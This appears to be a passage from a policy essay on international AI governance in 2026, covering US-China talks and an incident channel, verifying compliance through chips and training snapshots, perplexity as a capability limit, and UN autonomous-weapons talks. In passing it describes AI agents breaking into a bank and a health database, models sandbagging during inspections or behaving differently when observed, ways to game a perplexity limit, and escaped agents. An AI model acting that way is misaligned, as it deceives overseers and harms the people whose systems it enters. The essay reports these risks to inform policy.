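The most questionable number in the example is the 4. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world permanently might use 10 instead, and would then want to race unless the added risk was above 35 percent. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has described victory over China as what counts most in the AI race. However, the prize is that large only if the winner can control what it has built. A system powerful enough to dominate the world would probably also be harder to control, so anyone who assumes a larger prize should also assume a higher risk.

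### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have at least begun to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

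The White House's version says the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's calls it AI. More seriously, Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the incident qualified and whether to explain how the agent got in, which could reveal a software flaw that American spies wanted to keep for themselves.

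CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

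By November the American government sounded more interested. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but not what it meant.

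The accounts of what they agreed differ a good deal in strength.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Firmest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed | Both governments' written lists, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Both governments' written lists, September |
| Sharing methods of testing models | Bessent expected it | Xi wanted more communication on safety risks | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
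| Guardrails | Trump said some were needed | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | The leaders' own remarks, 19 November |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders had agreed | Absent from Xinhua's report of the meeting | Bessent's television interview, 20 November |

The military agreement would be the most important if it were firm. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But the claim comes from a television interview he gave the day after the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes only a general remark by Xi about human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that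 neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The word "major" is also vague, and a general who orders an attack but lets a thousand drones choose their own targets would arguably still comply.

The United States and China can negotiate faster than 193 governments can, and they can share secrets that neither would tell the UN. But the larger bodies are still needed, because the channel between Washington and Beijing excludes every other country. Australia would not have learned through it that an American agent had entered its health statistics database, and would have no say in preventing the next case.

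Nuclear history suggests a better division of labour, in which the two leading powers draft terms and other governments amend and adopt them. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments then won changes, including the promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The two powers' deal gave the committee a text to discuss, but it could not have bound anyone else without the committee's wider negotiations. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put even a definition of a serious AI incident in writing, the G20 and the UN could then adopt it.

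### Checking compliance

Advanced AI chips are the easiest thing to check. They come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, so inspectors could start with the makers' sales records. Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

Inspectors who know where the chips are can then ask what they are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method in 2023. The chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors choose some snapshots at random and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the record accounts for them. A developer that hides some of its work runs a greater risk with every check:

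chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − share of snapshots hidden)^(number of checks)

If 5 percent of the snapshots don't match the record and inspectors check 60 of them, they will find at least one discrepancy about 95 percent of the time. But this works only for chips the inspectors know about, because the sample can't include snapshots from a secret data centre.

Reinforcement learning makes verification harder. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and gets rewarded for success. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like a model answering customers, so an inspector at a busy data centre cannot easily tell whether the model is being used or trained. Test results are even harder to verify. A developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous task during an inspection, and some models behave differently under observation even without being trained to.

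An agreement also needs a limit that both sides can measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

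Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Inspectors would show it a passage one word at a time and note the probability that it had given to each word that actually came next. (Models really predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of those probabilities

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that gives both words a probability of 1/2 has a better, lower perplexity of 2. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more data. Inspectors could measure it with a secret passage of text, without learning how the developer trained the model.

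Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, two agents may predict text equally well even though only one has been trained to find flaws in software.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model less confident in all its predictions, which would worsen its score without making it worse at hacking.

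His last objection is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to the limit would have a reason to do more of it. This is also the kind of training that inspectors would find hardest to recognise. It rewards success, sometimes regardless of how the model achieves it, which could encourage the sort of rule-breaking seen in the July breach.

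These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but much weaker against having limits at all. Negotiators could combine perplexity with a limit on total computing, including reinforcement learning, and with tests of particular dangerous skills. A developer would then have to cheat on all three and keep the results consistent. A bigger weakness is that the proposal is for companies. An agreement on a measure between two American rivals would be progress, but it would not bind Google or DeepSeek.

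Governments have accepted imperfect checks before. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 on nuclear missiles relied on each side's own satellites, because the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in. Each side could use its satellites to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. In 1987, the two countries agreed to inspections on each other's territory. Counting chips and data centres could be a similar first step for AI. It would miss small secret projects, but it might give each government enough confidence to limit its largest training runs.

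### Consensus, and the talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are the best available test of how requiring consensus affects negotiations on an AI treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member countries can block a decision. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. These weapons are a narrower subject than frontier AI, and governments have been discussing them for more than a decade.

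The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

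They did not get it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. On 21 November the conference agreed to another two years of work. A group of experts will "elaborate" an international agreement in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

Russia's argument has some merit, because the laws of war already require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use. But most participating governments replied that those laws were not written for targeting decisions made by machines. If a drone misidentifies a family's car as an army vehicle and kills them, for example, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or nobody has broken the law.

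The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that states had decided to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Both views are partly right, since the experts must now draft an agreement, but the states that build the most advanced weapons have promised nothing.

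The day before the conference ended, Bessent had presented human control of major military action as one of Trump's main achievements in Asia. But the American government then opposed starting talks on a treaty about a closely related subject. It may have preferred a private understanding with China to rules that outsiders could hold it to.

Governments blocked by a consensus rule usually negotiate somewhere else. In 1996, when members of the same convention could agree only on weak limits for landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside it. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the ban was still worth having because dozens of armies used landmines, and each one that stopped saved lives.

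Changing the voting rule would work less well for frontier AI, where so few countries matter. A treaty without the United States and China would cover Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Google DeepMind's work in London, but would miss most of the danger. The deeper obstacle in Geneva was the opposition of powerful states, and a majority vote would not have made them give up their weapons. A new voting rule would help mainly with tasks that do not need every major power to take part, such as building a test centre or writing a first draft.

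Agreement may also be easier to reach on AI safety than in the weapons talks. Generals want autonomous weapons because they expect to win battles with them. No government wants an AI system it cannot stop, so the two leading powers share an interest in preventing loss of control, whereas they have no such shared interest on drones. They could still disagree about how likely loss of control is and how much to slow development to avoid it.

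### Countries that fear being left out

Many governments worry most about having too little access to AI. In the Security Council's debate of September 2025, Somalia and Sierra Leone warned that AI's uneven spread left vulnerable countries at risk, according to the Stimson Center. Algeria pointed to poor internet coverage and a lack of regulation across Africa, and feared that the continent would become a "lab rat" for other people's technology. Kenya and Guyana wanted to use AI for health care and for coping with climate change.

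These priorities are reasonable. A health minister whose rural clinics have no doctors can expect benefits from a good diagnostic model this year. The chance that a laboratory in California loses control of an AI agent may seem remote, and the minister can do little about it. A limit on AI can also look like rich countries trying to keep their advantage, especially when they propose it soon after their own companies have taken the lead.

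But a limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect the clinics. Only a few companies can afford such runs, and most of them are American or Chinese. Sierra Leone could go on using existing models, adapting them to local languages and building services with them. It would miss whatever the next generation of models would have brought, perhaps including new medicines. That would be a real loss, but every other country would share it, and poorer countries have the fewest means of protecting their banks and hospitals if something goes wrong.

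The complaint about fairness is therefore a reason to combine limits with help, as governments did successfully to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten extra years to meet most of its limits. China and India still held back because replacing the banned chemicals would cost money. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover that cost, and both countries soon joined the protocol.

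A similar bargain on AI might offer computing power, training and access to safe models in return for support for common safety rules. It would be harder to define than the Montreal fund's, which paid for specific things such as converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody can say how much AI would be enough, and the question would come up again with each new model. The United States, the richest member, would probably also be the hardest to persuade, since it wants to share the technology on its own terms.

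Fairness also matters because poorer countries have a majority in the General Assembly, so a proposal for a new UN institution would need many of their votes. If its founders offer only protection from a danger that those countries consider a low priority, China can win their support for a weaker text by offering capacity-building.

### Diplomacy and the pace of releases

Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador at the Geneva conference, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats were very slow. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and was selling the more advanced Mythos 5 by 12 June, 66 days later. The UN took 17 months to go from its Advisory Body's report to appointing the Scientific Panel.

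At the rates of progress that the Panel estimated, the time AI models can work alone would grow from one hour to between five and 19 hours during 17 months of negotiations, so a treaty that precisely described the models available at the start would be out of date before anyone signed it.

Some of this delay is avoidable. Negotiators can put the purpose and procedure in the treaty and leave the numerical limits to a smaller body that meets often. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members without new ratification. An AI agreement could update its threshold for large training runs the same way. But the United States and China would have to accept in advance that others could outvote them, and neither is likely to do that. If both keep a veto over every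 change, the threshold may still become outdated.

National governments can also act while the talks go on. Aguirre wants every country to require licences before companies develop or release advanced systems, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Countries can pass such laws without a treaty, and the American ban of June showed how fast a government can withdraw a model from use. But a small country that excludes the leading models mostly hurts its own businesses, so it would be wise to act with larger ones.

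The competition that diplomats are trying to restrain is also part of the reason AI moves so fast, because companies release models quickly when their rivals do. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, even for a year, negotiators would have more time to write good rules. But the first delay has to come before any of those rules exist, and a short, informal understanding between the United States and China seems the most plausible way to get one.

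### The danger of a powerful global body

All the replies so far depend on the assumption that a stronger agreement would be good. Some opponents of such an agreement think that an international body able to control AI would itself be dangerous, as the United States has argued in the Security Council and the G20. People worried about catastrophe usually give this view less attention than it deserves.

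A body that could stop dangerous AI training would need the power to locate chips, enter data centres, monitor researchers and punish those who cheat. People could challenge a search in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a government could use the same inspections to find out which of its citizens owned computers it did not control, and claim that it was only meeting its international commitments.

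*The Totalitarian Threat*, a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, makes a related argument. Dictatorships have usually had freer neighbours, which show their subjects that life could be better and give them somewhere to flee. A tyrannical world government would have no neighbours, so it might last for a very long time. An AI agency is far from a world government, but if advanced AI becomes the main source of economic and military strength, whoever decides who may build it will have an unusual amount of power.

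A global body could also make mistakes. When countries regulate separately, those that are too strict can see what they are missing, and others can learn from those that are too lax. A single regulator that wrongly rejected a safe model would deny it to everyone, including hospitals and the engineers who repair software flaws. Wrongly approving a dangerous model might do even more damage, because governments that trusted the approval would have stopped checking for themselves. The largest developers might also come to favor the system, since they can afford lawyers and compliance departments and their smaller competitors often can't.

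Even without such a body, some can still have too much power. The American government acted alone when it imposed its ban in June, which cut off users all over the world. The leading companies decide for themselves how risky their agents are, and the people whose systems those agents enter have no say. If control of AI is going to be concentrated anyway, an international body would at least give other countries some influence over how the powerful use it.

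Its founders could also limit the danger by restricting inspectors to sites with thousands of chips, allowing appeals to independent judges, requiring the body to publish every decision that did not reveal secrets, and making its powers expire after ten years unless members renewed them. But appeals would take time, a high chip threshold would make cheating easier, and an expiry date would give every powerful member a chance to leave.

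The case against global control therefore applies much more strongly to some proposals than to others. A common definition of an incident, or a duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent, gives nobody the power to stop anyone's work, and it is hard to see how a tyrant would exploit it. But people who want a worldwide body with the power to forbid training runs or research need to show that the catastrophe they fear is likely enough to justify it, and that the body would be harder to abuse than the companies and governments it would restrain.
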